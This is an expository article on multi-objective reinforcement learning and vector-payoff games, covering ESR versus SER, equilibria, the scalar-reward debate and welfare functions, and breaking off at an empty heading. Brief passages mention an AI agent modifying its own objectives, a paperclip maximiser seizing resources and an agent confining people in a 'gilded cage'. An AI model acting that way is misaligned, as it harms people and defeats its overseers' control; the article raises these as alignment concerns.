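# Aligning agents that have several competing objectives: multi-objective reinforcement learning and games with vector payoffs

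## Background: vector rewards, games and two ways to average

In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent learns from rewards that are vectors, or lists of numbers, with one number for each objective the agent should do well on. An AI system that has to complete its tasks without harming anyone or treating some users worse than others has at least three objectives. When several such agents act in the same environment, each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the natural model is a game with vector payoffs. Most of the difficulties specific to this subject come from turning a vector into a single number, either before or after averaging over chance, which ordinary reinforcement learning and game theory don't have to do.

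### From one reward to several

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

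The multi-objective version changes only the reward. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as the same process with a reward function whose output is a vector. A traffic controller, for instance, might receive one number for keeping delays short and another for the volume of traffic it lets through. The return is then a vector as well, and so is the expected return of a policy π, its value vector:

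$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{r}_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

With a single reward, an agent can rank any two policies that start from the same state or call them tied. This is not always possible with two objectives. For example, a policy worth (5, 1) is better than a policy worth (3, 4) on the first objective but worse on the second. Some policies can still be compared, because one vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For example, (5, 4) dominates both (5, 1) and (3, 4). Discarding every dominated policy leaves the Pareto front, which may still contain many policies.

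Choosing among those requires judging how much each objective matters. A utility function, or scalarisation function, expresses that judgement by mapping each vector to one number. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the normalised prices per kilo and the utility is the money the minerals will fetch. Other utility functions are nonlinear, such as the product p₁ · p₂, which favours balance between two objectives, or a threshold function, which is zero until some objective reaches a required minimum.

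Roijers and colleagues generally ask that a utility function be strictly increasing, meaning that a gain on one objective with no loss on any other always raises utility. A dominated policy is then never the best one, so it can be discarded. A threshold function is not strictly increasing, because improvements that stay below the threshold don't raise utility.

### Games and stable outcomes

A finite normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for every player in every combination of actions. The players each choose once, at the same time. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

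| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player can choose a single action, which is a pure strategy, or draw an action at random with chosen probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs in the cells of the payoff table, weighted by the probability of each cell. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies.

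Suppose the column player cooperates with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is −q − 3(1 − q) = 2q − 3 from cooperating and −2(1 − q) = 2q − 2 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so it is the row player's best response to any strategy, and by symmetry the column player's too. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to defect, even though both would do better by cooperating, at −1 each instead of −2. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain by defecting alone.

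Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever action one player commits to, the other can beat it, and the loser then wants to switch. The only equilibrium is mixed. Paper's expected payoff is the probability that the opponent plays rock minus the probability that the opponent plays scissors, and the payoffs of rock and scissors are similar differences. The three payoffs sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. They are all zero only when the opponent plays each action with probability 1/3, so both players must do this in equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game whose payoffs are single numbers has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

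### A game with vector payoffs

A multi-objective normal-form game (MONFG) has the same parts, except that each cell holds a vector for every player. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) opens with a small example. Two commuters, X and Y, make the same journey, and each chooses between taxi and train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while a train ticket costs 5 and the train takes 30. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare. Each vector lists money and then time, both negative because commuters want less of each. X's vector comes first in each cell.

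| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | (−10, −10); (−10, −10) | (−20, −10); (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | (−5, −30); (−20, −10) | (−5, −30); (−5, −30) |

In the top left cell, X and Y share a taxi, so each pays 10 and travels for 10. In the top right, X takes the taxi alone, pays 20 and travels for 10, while Y takes the train, pays 5 and travels for 30. In the bottom left, they swap roles. In the bottom right, both take the train, and each still pays 5 and travels for 30 because each needs a ticket.

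X needs a utility function to pick a best response, because Pareto dominance does not rank X's two options, the taxi and the train. In both columns, the taxi is faster and the train is cheaper. Sharing a taxi dominates riding in one alone, but Y decides which of those happens.

Suppose both commuters score outcomes linearly, with weight 0.7 on money and 0.3 on time. A shared taxi is worth −10, a taxi alone −17 and the train −12.5. Each commuter wants to do whatever the other does, so the game has two pure equilibria, one with both in the taxi and one with both on the train. With equal weights and the same payoff vectors, the shared taxi is still worth −10, but the taxi alone is worth −15 and the train −17.5. The taxi is now the best response to either choice, so the shared taxi is the only equilibrium.

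### Utility of each outcome, or utility of the average

The calculations so far looked at one cell at a time. Once players mix, a joint strategy leads to several cells with various probabilities, and there are two places to put the utility function. Write $\mathbf{p}_i(a)$ for player i's payoff vector when the players take the joint action a, $u_i$ for that player's utility function, and $s_j(a_j)$ for the probability that player j takes its part of a. The expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages:

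$$\text{ESR}_i = \mathbb{E}[u_i(\mathbf{p}_i)] = \sum_{a} u_i\big(\mathbf{p}_i(a)\big) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j)$$

The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion averages the vectors and then applies the utility function to the result:

$$\text{SER}_i = u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i]\big) = u_i\left(\sum_{a} \mathbf{p}_i(a) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j)\right)$$

The word "returns" comes from reinforcement learning, where the discounted sum of reward vectors replaces the payoff vector in both definitions. The utility function then acts on this sum over a whole run, not on the reward at each step.

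Ropke and colleagues show the difference with another commuter, whose utility from speed and comfort is u(p₁, p₂) = p₁ · p₂. The two possible outcomes, (0, 2) and (2, 0), are equally likely.

$$\text{ESR} = \tfrac12 (0 \cdot 2) + \tfrac12 (2 \cdot 0) = 0$$

$$\text{SER} = u\big(\tfrac12(0,2) + \tfrac12(2,0)\big) = u(1,1) = 1$$

The commuter gets nothing from this arrangement under ESR, because every trip fails completely on one of the two objectives. Under SER, the arrangement is as good as taking a moderately fast, moderately comfortable trip every day, even though the commuter never takes one.

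The right figure depends on what the commuter cares about. The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues links ESR to cases where the result of a single run matters, such as when a traveller cannot be late on any day, and SER to cases where the average over many runs matters, such as when a traveller has a monthly budget.

SER does not always give the higher value. If the two outcomes stay the same but the utility function becomes p₁² + p₂², which favours lopsided results, each trip has a utility of 4. ESR is therefore 4, while SER is only 2, the utility of the average vector (1, 1). Which criterion gives the higher value depends on how the utility function curves between the possible outcomes. The two criteria give the same value when every player uses a pure strategy and each cell holds one fixed vector, because the outcome is then certain.

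They also agree whenever the utility function is linear. With weights $w_o$ on the objectives o, one line is enough:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{p})] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o} w_o\, p_o\Big] = \sum_{o} w_o\, \mathbb{E}[p_o] = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}]\big)$$

The middle step holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the commuter gave speed and comfort equal weight, each trip would be worth 1 and so would the average trip. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) extend this to games in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*. With linear utility, the inequalities that define a Nash equilibrium are the same under ESR and SER, so the equilibria are the same too. This argument fails for nonlinear utility functions. Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in every finite MONFG under ESR, but under SER a game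 may have none.

### Origins

Games with vector payoffs go back to Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). For two-player games whose payoffs are single numbers, the minimax theorem gives the level of payoff a player can secure in one play, whatever the opponent does. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains that this one-play guarantee fails when payoffs have two or more components, so Blackwell asked whether a player who repeats the game forever can steer the average payoff vector into a chosen set. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games* restates the answer for closed convex sets. A player who sees the opponent's past choices can do this if and only if, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.

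The study of equilibria in games with vector payoffs began with a military problem. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, recount that Rigby's operations research group had modelled a combat situation in which each pair of strategies produced both a delay to the moving forces and losses among them. Some exchange rate between delay and losses had to exist, but every attempt to estimate it failed. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, had already worked out how to proceed without one, by assigning each player weights for the components, solving the ordinary game that results, and repeating this for all possible weights. The weights may differ between players, so a zero-sum vector game can become a numerical game that is not zero-sum. Shapley assumed that players respond linearly to probability mixtures, so the choice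 between ESR and SER did not arise. It received little attention for decades because, according to Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), most later work on these games also assumed linear utility. The utility-based approach came from research on single agents. Roijers and colleagues proposed using what is known about the user's utility function to derive which policies count as solutions, whereas much earlier work had simply taken the Pareto front as the answer. Rădulescu and colleagues brought the approach to games in 2020, in what they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of how ESR and SER differ when there are several agents.

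## Deciding whether to keep the objectives separate

A designer who already knows how much each objective matters can weight the objectives in advance, combine them into a single reward at each step and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping the rewards separate, as a vector, usually takes more computation, and the amount grows with the number of objectives. The first decision is therefore whether using a vector achieves anything that a well-chosen single reward can't.

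### Why alignment seems to need several objectives

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) examines proposals for keeping increasingly capable AI systems beneficial to people. Some proposals constrain the system with ethical principles, others with laws or safety rules. All of them require a decision-maker to weigh factors that can conflict.

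The paper represents these frameworks, including ethics and law, as utility functions. Vamplew and colleagues object to the standard rule for acting on them, maximum expected utility, under which an agent gives each possible outcome one number and takes the action with the highest average. They found that this rule gives too little support for weighing conflicting factors, and proposed keeping the utilities as a vector, with one component for each factor, and using a nonlinear rule to select actions. Such a rule might pick the most productive action among those whose expected harm stays below a limit. An agent that works this way averages each component before applying the rule, which is the SER criterion.

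Separate objectives can also act as checks on one another. In an Alignment Forum essay, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert worry about an agent that pursues human happiness by keeping people in a "gilded cage". An objective for human autonomy would count against that plan. They also acknowledge that more objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, so the agent may be no easier to predict. If its objectives conflict strongly, it may have an incentive to modify or remove some of them. Someone also has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. The need for checks doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, because a designer could subtract a penalty for lost autonomy from a reward for happiness.

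### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, which they define as a single number received at every step. They argue that even a simple goal demands many abilities if the environment is rich enough. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, with a separate objective for each, and had struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero learned all of these, and also learned to balance influence against territory without anyone specifying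 the weights, because both affect the chance of winning.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward will also solve the special cases. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper, said after a 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

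In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied that scalar reward is a special case of vector reward. A scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but turning a vector into a scalar discards information.

A weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose three policies reliably produce (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them dominates another. With any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more, so a user who wants balance can't get it by adjusting the weights. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average (5, 5), which helps a user who cares about averages, but a user who needs both objectives in every run still wants (4, 4).

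A scalar reward also fixes the objectives' weights before learning starts. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose engineers combine travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one hand-tuned reward. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the engineers have to redefine the reward and retrain the car. An agent that had learned about each component separately could already have a suitable policy for the new weights and switch to it immediately.

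Their most serious objection concerns safety. To illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward can produce, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent might learn to invent technologies or build a corporation to collect more. This example reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. They conclude that even if scalar rewards are enough for general intelligence, they are not enough for general intelligence that is aligned with people.

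The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from, and Vamplew and colleagues accept it for knowledge, learning and imitation. They also accept that the practical difficulty of designing a good scalar reward does not count against a theoretical hypothesis. AlphaZero is weak evidence about trade-offs between values, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at Go. The pebble collector illustrates the danger of leaving something important out of the reward, but a designer can make the same mistake with a vector. The harder question is whether there are trade-offs that no scalar reward can capture.

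### Scalar utility and the independence axiom

The main objection to multi-objective learning, raised by a commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues, is that an agent that computes a vector V and then applies a scalarisation function S is doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). The commenter still thought the vector was useful because people can inspect it and can change S while the agent is running. The objection is incomplete because it doesn't address whether the agent applies S before or after averaging.

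The classic account of when one number is enough comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four axioms for reinforcement learning:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
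- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. When the outcomes are payoff vectors, that expected utility is E[u(**p**)], which is the ESR criterion. The function u can be as nonlinear as the user likes. Someone who accepts the axioms can therefore have several objectives, want balance between them, and still maximise the expectation of a single number.

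Bowling and colleagues explain the independence axiom with two coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only on heads. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since the part that two lotteries share doesn't affect which one is preferred.

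Nonlinear utility under SER generally breaks this axiom. Take a commuter whose utility is the product of speed and comfort, and three kinds of trip, A = (3, 1), B = (0, 4) and C = (4, 0). A alone is worth 3 and B alone is worth 0, so the commuter prefers A. Mixing each of them half and half with C gives:

$$u\big(\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 C\big) = u(3.5,\ 0.5) = 1.75$$

$$u\big(\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 C\big) = u(2,\ 2) = 4$$

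The preference reverses even though both mixtures contain the same share of C. B is worth nothing on its own, but its comfort makes up for C's discomfort when SER averages the two. Under ESR the mixtures are worth 1.5 and 0, so the mixture containing A is still preferred.

Other nonlinear functions run into the same problem. Suppose SER preferences did satisfy all four axioms. Some function v would then represent them by its expectation. But SER treats every lottery exactly like its average vector, so v would need to satisfy

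$$\mathbb{E}[v(\mathbf{p})] = v\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}]\big)$$

for every lottery, and only linear functions, with or without an added constant, do that. So an SER preference that obeys the axioms must rank average vectors in the same order as some weighted sum does.

Limits on averages cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that maximise one expected reward while keeping another above a minimum, and conclude that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. For example, suppose the first number in each pair is performance and the second is a safety margin whose average must not fall below zero. A = (1, 0) is better than B = (3, −1), because B breaks the limit. Mixing each half and half with C = (0, 1) gives averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). Both mixtures respect the limit and the one containing B performs better, so the preference reverses, which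 violates independence.

Given this result, Silver and colleagues are right that one number can express the goal, even a nonlinear one, if the user cares about every single run and accepts the axioms. But Vamplew and colleagues are right about users with a nonlinear utility over averages, which no expected utility over single runs can express. A defender of scalar reward can still reply that such preferences are unreasonable. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether goals that break the axioms are reasonable.

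Sometimes the conflict disappears once the user describes the outcome differently. A traveller with a monthly budget may violate independence over single trips because they care about the whole month. If the month is treated as one outcome, and the utility function is applied to the average trip in that month, the criterion is ESR again. The ranking is nearly the same as under SER over trips, because the average of many independent trips is close to the expected trip.

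Other critics reject an axiom outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a scalar reward can capture every goal only if no goals are incomparable or incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which a person might be unable to rank, violating the completeness axiom. Giving safety strict priority over performance violates continuity, because any chance of more safety, however small, then outweighs any gain in performance. Bowling and colleagues note that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions, as Hausner showed in 1953.

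### What a reward at each step can express

Even a user who accepts all four axioms may not get a usable reward from them. The utility function applies to a whole run, while a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards step by step. Bowling and colleagues describe a trivial fix, which is to reward the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, but each can depend on the entire history, whereas standard methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise find that the usual sum of scalar rewards requires further constraints on preferences.

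Vamplew and colleagues give the example of an agent that should maximise one objective as long as a second reaches a minimum. The running total of the second objective can pass the minimum and later fall below it, so the designer cannot score the run until it ends. The agent receives zero reward at every step before the end, which leaves it little to learn from during the run.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out exactly which multi-objective tasks a scalar Markov reward can express. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. A reward expresses the task if the expected return under that reward ranks every policy the same way in the same environment. They consider rankings that depend on the expected returns J₁, …, J_k of the separate objectives. If any scalar Markov reward expresses such a ranking, they prove, then a weighted sum of the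 original rewards does:

$$R(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s, a)$$

A single reward function can therefore express only those rankings of policies that some weighted sum of the objectives reproduces. Skalse and Abate show that this rules out giving one objective strict priority, ranking policies by their worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a worst-objective ranking in which the same objective is always the worst.

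A problem with one state is enough to see why ranking by the worst objective fails. Suppose the agent has two actions. The first earns 1 on the first objective, and the second earns 1 on the second. A policy that takes the first action with probability q at every step has expected returns

$$J_1 = \frac{q}{1-\gamma}, \qquad J_2 = \frac{1-q}{1-\gamma}$$

The smaller of the two returns is largest at q = 1/2, so that policy is strictly better than any other choice of q. With a scalar reward of x for the first action and y for the second, the return is (qx + (1 − q)y)/(1 − γ). This is a straight line in q, so it is either flat or highest at one end, and no choice of x and y makes q = 1/2 the single best policy.

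These rankings depend on expected returns, so they fall under SER. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable single runs in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore convert a return G into a standard risk-averse utility such as ln G. Silver and colleagues had claimed that scalar rewards can represent risk-averse utilities. Their definition of the environment lets rewards depend on history, so the claim can hold, but only outside the Markov setting that standard methods assume.

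How damaging this is depends on what "expressing a task" should mean. If it only means making one particular policy optimal, Skalse and Abate find that a suitable Markov reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They use the stricter definition, which also requires the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The weaker definition is also of little practical use, since a designer who could write down the desired policy would hardly need to train an agent to find it.

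### What other agents add

Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment. This works when one agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, but in a game every agent chooses its policy. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at two adjacent intersections. Each controller trades off throughput against fairness across its queues, and vehicles that leave one intersection join the queues at the other. One controller's signal plan therefore affects whether the other can let more traffic through without becoming less fair.

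The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell lists one controller's throughput and then its fairness, and the same table applies to the neighbour.

| | Neighbour favours the main road | Neighbour splits green time evenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Favour the main road** | (10, 2) | (6, 2) |
| **Split green time evenly** | (7, 6) | (7, 6) |

If the neighbour favours the main road, a large stream of cars arrives there, and neither of the controller's options dominates the other. If the neighbour splits its time evenly, favouring the main road gives the controller (6, 2), which is dominated by the (7, 6) it would get from splitting its time evenly too. Suppose two engineering teams work separately, and each assumes that the other intersection will favour the main road. One team cares most about throughput and favours the main road, while the other cares more about fairness and splits its time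 evenly. Each policy is efficient against the neighbour its team assumed, but together they give the first team's controller the dominated outcome (6, 2).

Lin and colleagues conclude that designers cannot compute efficient policies separately and then combine them, because the joint outcome also has to be stable. They propose the Pareto-Nash equilibrium to require both efficiency and stability. They add that the right balance between throughput and fairness differs between peak and off-peak hours, so the engineers may not know the weights when they train the controllers. Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning needs those weights before training, because each agent's reward has to be a single number.

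Vamplew and colleagues also used the multi-agent setting in their reply to Silver and colleagues. They point out that a game with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, though that can happen only under SER with nonlinear utility functions. This is also an odd argument for vectors, because keeping the objectives separate will not create a stable outcome if the users' preferences allow none. It may, however, stop a designer from hiding the problem with a convenient weighted sum.

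### Conflicts inside an agent, between agents and between people

The traffic signals can involve three conflicts. A single controller has to trade throughput against fairness. The two controllers can also work against each other, for example if each clears its own queues by filling the other's. And road users may disagree, with commuters wanting fast main roads and residents of side streets wanting short waits.

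A utility function resolves the trade-off within one controller but not the conflict between the two controllers, because neither chooses the other's actions. For that conflict, the most a designer can look for is a stable outcome. The disagreement among road users comes before both problems because it is about what the controllers should be designed to achieve.

Pluralistic alignment deals with disagreement among the people a system serves. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to represent this disagreement with vector rewards. A designer can give a component to each value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, or to each person. With one component per person, the utility function becomes a welfare function that determines how the system treats people whose interests conflict. The generalised Gini function, for instance,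 sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for two people, utilities of 2 and 10 score about 4.7, while 5 and 5 score 5. A plain average would rank the unequal result higher, at 6 against 5. A designer can also combine the two representations by giving each person a utility function over shared values and applying a welfare function to the resulting utilities, but Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that did this.

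The independence problem also arises with a fair welfare function. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A nonlinear welfare function therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people receives something they cannot share, and the welfare function is the product of their utilities. Under SER, the coin toss is better than picking one person, because it gives both a chance, but this preference violates independence. Under ESR, independence holds, but the coin toss is no better than picking one person, because one of them always ends up with nothing.

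Someone also has to choose the welfare function. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a function written in advance may represent average preferences and neglect minorities. The alternative is to learn a set of policies and let the people affected choose one by consultation or vote, but this takes time and introduces the known limitations of voting systems. Most existing algorithms are also efficient only for a few objectives, and most work considers two to four. One well-known psychological theory of basic human values would need ten objectives, and using one component per person could require far more.

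### When one scalar reward is enough

One scalar reward per agent is enough if the answer to all four of these questions is yes for every agent in the system.

1. Does the designer know the weights before training? If not, the agent should learn policies for a range of weights, so that someone can choose among them later.
2. Will the weights stay the same while the agent is in use? A designer can write a predictable change such as rush hour into the reward, but a change in public opinion would mean retraining.
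3. Is the utility function linear? If it is nonlinear but applies to each run, a scalar reward still works as long as it can depend on the history of the run. If it is nonlinear and applies to the average, no scalar reward will rank all policies correctly in general.
4. Do the people whom the agent serves agree on the weights? If they don't, a single number settles the dispute in someone's favour without showing whose.

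## Choosing the utility functions and when to apply them

A designer who keeps the objectives separate must still eventually turn payoff vectors into single numbers. The designer has to choose a utility function for each agent and decide whether to apply it to single runs or to averages over runs, and both choices depend on whom the agents serve.

### Whose utility counts

In their 2019 survey, Rădulescu and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by their rewards and utilities. The agents may all receive the same reward vector (team reward), or each may receive its own. They may share one utility function (team utility), have separate ones (individual utility), or follow a rule that combines everyone's interests into a measure of social welfare (social choice).

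| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Several agents work for one company | Friends choose a holiday together but want different things from it | An outside observer wants the friends' choice to be fair |
| **Individual rewards** | Ruled out | Commuters choose between taxi and train | An auctioneer weighs the quality of the winning bid against fair payments |

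Rădulescu and colleagues rule out one cell because agents with the same utility function still get different utilities if they apply it to different payoff vectors. For example, if both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on money and only X takes the taxi, X's utility is −17 and Y's is −12.5. A company that owns both agents and wants the highest total utility has in effect adopted a social-choice rule.

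When agents share a team reward and a team utility, the problem is in principle a single-agent one, because one controller could pick every agent's actions. The difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

With a team reward and individual utilities, the agents receive the same reward but may value it differently. In the survey's example, players of an online role-playing game go on quests together. Each player can expect the same experience points, currency and equipment from a quest, but they prefer different quests because these rewards matter more to some players than to others. The agents can look for a stable joint plan, meaning one that nobody wants to abandon, or they can negotiate a plan. A negotiated plan can be better for everyone than any stable plan, but only if the agents have to keep to the deal. Because they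 share a reward, the agents agree on which plans are Pareto-dominated. With individual rewards, a plan can be dominated for one agent but not for another, so the agents may not be able to discard it.

A designer who takes the social-choice view decides which outcomes are desirable and then gives the agents reasons to bring them about. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, does this with payments that leave agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. This is demanding in practice because the agents have to state their preferences exactly and the planner usually has to find optimal or near-optimal policies.

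If each objective is one agent's interest, a designer who wants fairness can start with Lorenz dominance, which needs no welfare function. It sorts each vector from lowest to highest, takes running totals, and compares the totals by Pareto dominance. The vector (2, 10) becomes (2, 12) and (6, 6) becomes (6, 12), so (6, 6) Lorenz-dominates (2, 10). Both have the same sum, but (6, 6) divides it more equally. The vector (5, 5) becomes (5, 10), which is higher than (2, 12) in the first total but lower in the second, so neither (5, 5) nor (2, 10) Lorenz-dominates the other. Lorenz dominance therefore can't determine how much total value to give up for equality. The weights of the generalised Gini function determine that trade-off.

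### Common utility functions

Under SER, a lot depends on how a utility function treats mixtures of payoff vectors. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of them, and quasiconvex if a mixture is never better than the better of them. For any vectors **x** and **y** and any λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{quasiconcave:}\quad u\big(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}\big) \ge \min\{u(\mathbf{x}), u(\mathbf{y})\}$$

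$$\text{quasiconvex:}\quad u\big(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}\big) \le \max\{u(\mathbf{x}), u(\mathbf{y})\}$$

Ropke and colleagues interpret quasiconcave utility as a preference for moderate results on every objective over an extreme result on one. Under SER, a player with quasiconvex utility gains nothing by mixing actions. The table lists the main forms for two objectives.

| Form | Formula | Preference | Shape |
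|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ | A fixed exchange rate between objectives | Quasiconcave and quasiconvex |
| Product | p₁ · p₂ | Balance, with no value if either objective is zero | Quasiconcave if payoffs are never negative |
| Minimum | min(p₁, p₂) | Only the worst objective counts | Quasiconcave |
| Sum of squares | p₁² + p₂² | Lopsided results | Quasiconvex |
| Pass mark | r if p₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Reaching a required level t, for a fixed benefit r | Quasiconcave and quasiconvex, but discontinuous |
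| Output under a limit | p₁ if p₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | As much of p₁ as possible once p₂ is acceptable | Quasiconcave if p₁ is never negative, but discontinuous |
| Lexicographic order | Compare p₂ first and use p₁ only to break ties | Absolute priority for p₂ | Mixtures behave as with a weighted sum, but the order is discontinuous |
| Loss-averse sum | f(p₁) + f(p₂), where f rises less and less steeply | Avoiding losses before seeking gains | Quasiconcave |

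The weighted sum suits objectives that have market prices, like the minerals in the mining example.

An advantage of the product is that changing one objective's units, for example from euros to cents, leaves the ranking unchanged. It fails when payoffs are negative. In the commuting game, sharing a taxi gives (−10, −10), with a product of 100, and taking one alone gives (−20, −10), with a product of 200, so the worse trip gets the higher score. The designer could avoid this by replacing costs with savings relative to a worst case.

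The minimum does depend on units, and it gives no credit for improving anything except the worst objective. The Tchebycheff function, which Roijers and colleagues discuss, is a more flexible relative. It penalises the largest weighted distance from an optimistic target **z**, plus a tiny share ε of all the distances:

$$u(\mathbf{p}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|z_i - p_i| \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,|z_i - p_i|$$

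The second term ensures that every improvement towards the target raises the utility. Perny and Weng proved that every policy on the Pareto front is the best one under this function for some choice of weights, which is not true of the weighted sum. Like other nonlinear functions, the Tchebycheff function has to be applied to the total reward of a run. Suppose the target is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, ε is 0.01, and a run yields rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total equals the target, so the utility is 0. Scoring each reward separately would give −1.515 each time, for a sum of −3.03.

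No function can represent a lexicographic order with single numbers for all possible vectors. If safety has priority over output, each level of safety needs its own interval of utilities to leave room for different outputs, but there are more levels of safety than separate intervals on the number line. A common compromise is to maximise min(p₂, t) first, where p₂ is safety and t is a threshold, and then maximise output, p₁, among the options that tie. The agent stops pursuing safety once it reaches t, but still favours the safer of two options when both fall short.

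### Loss-averse functions

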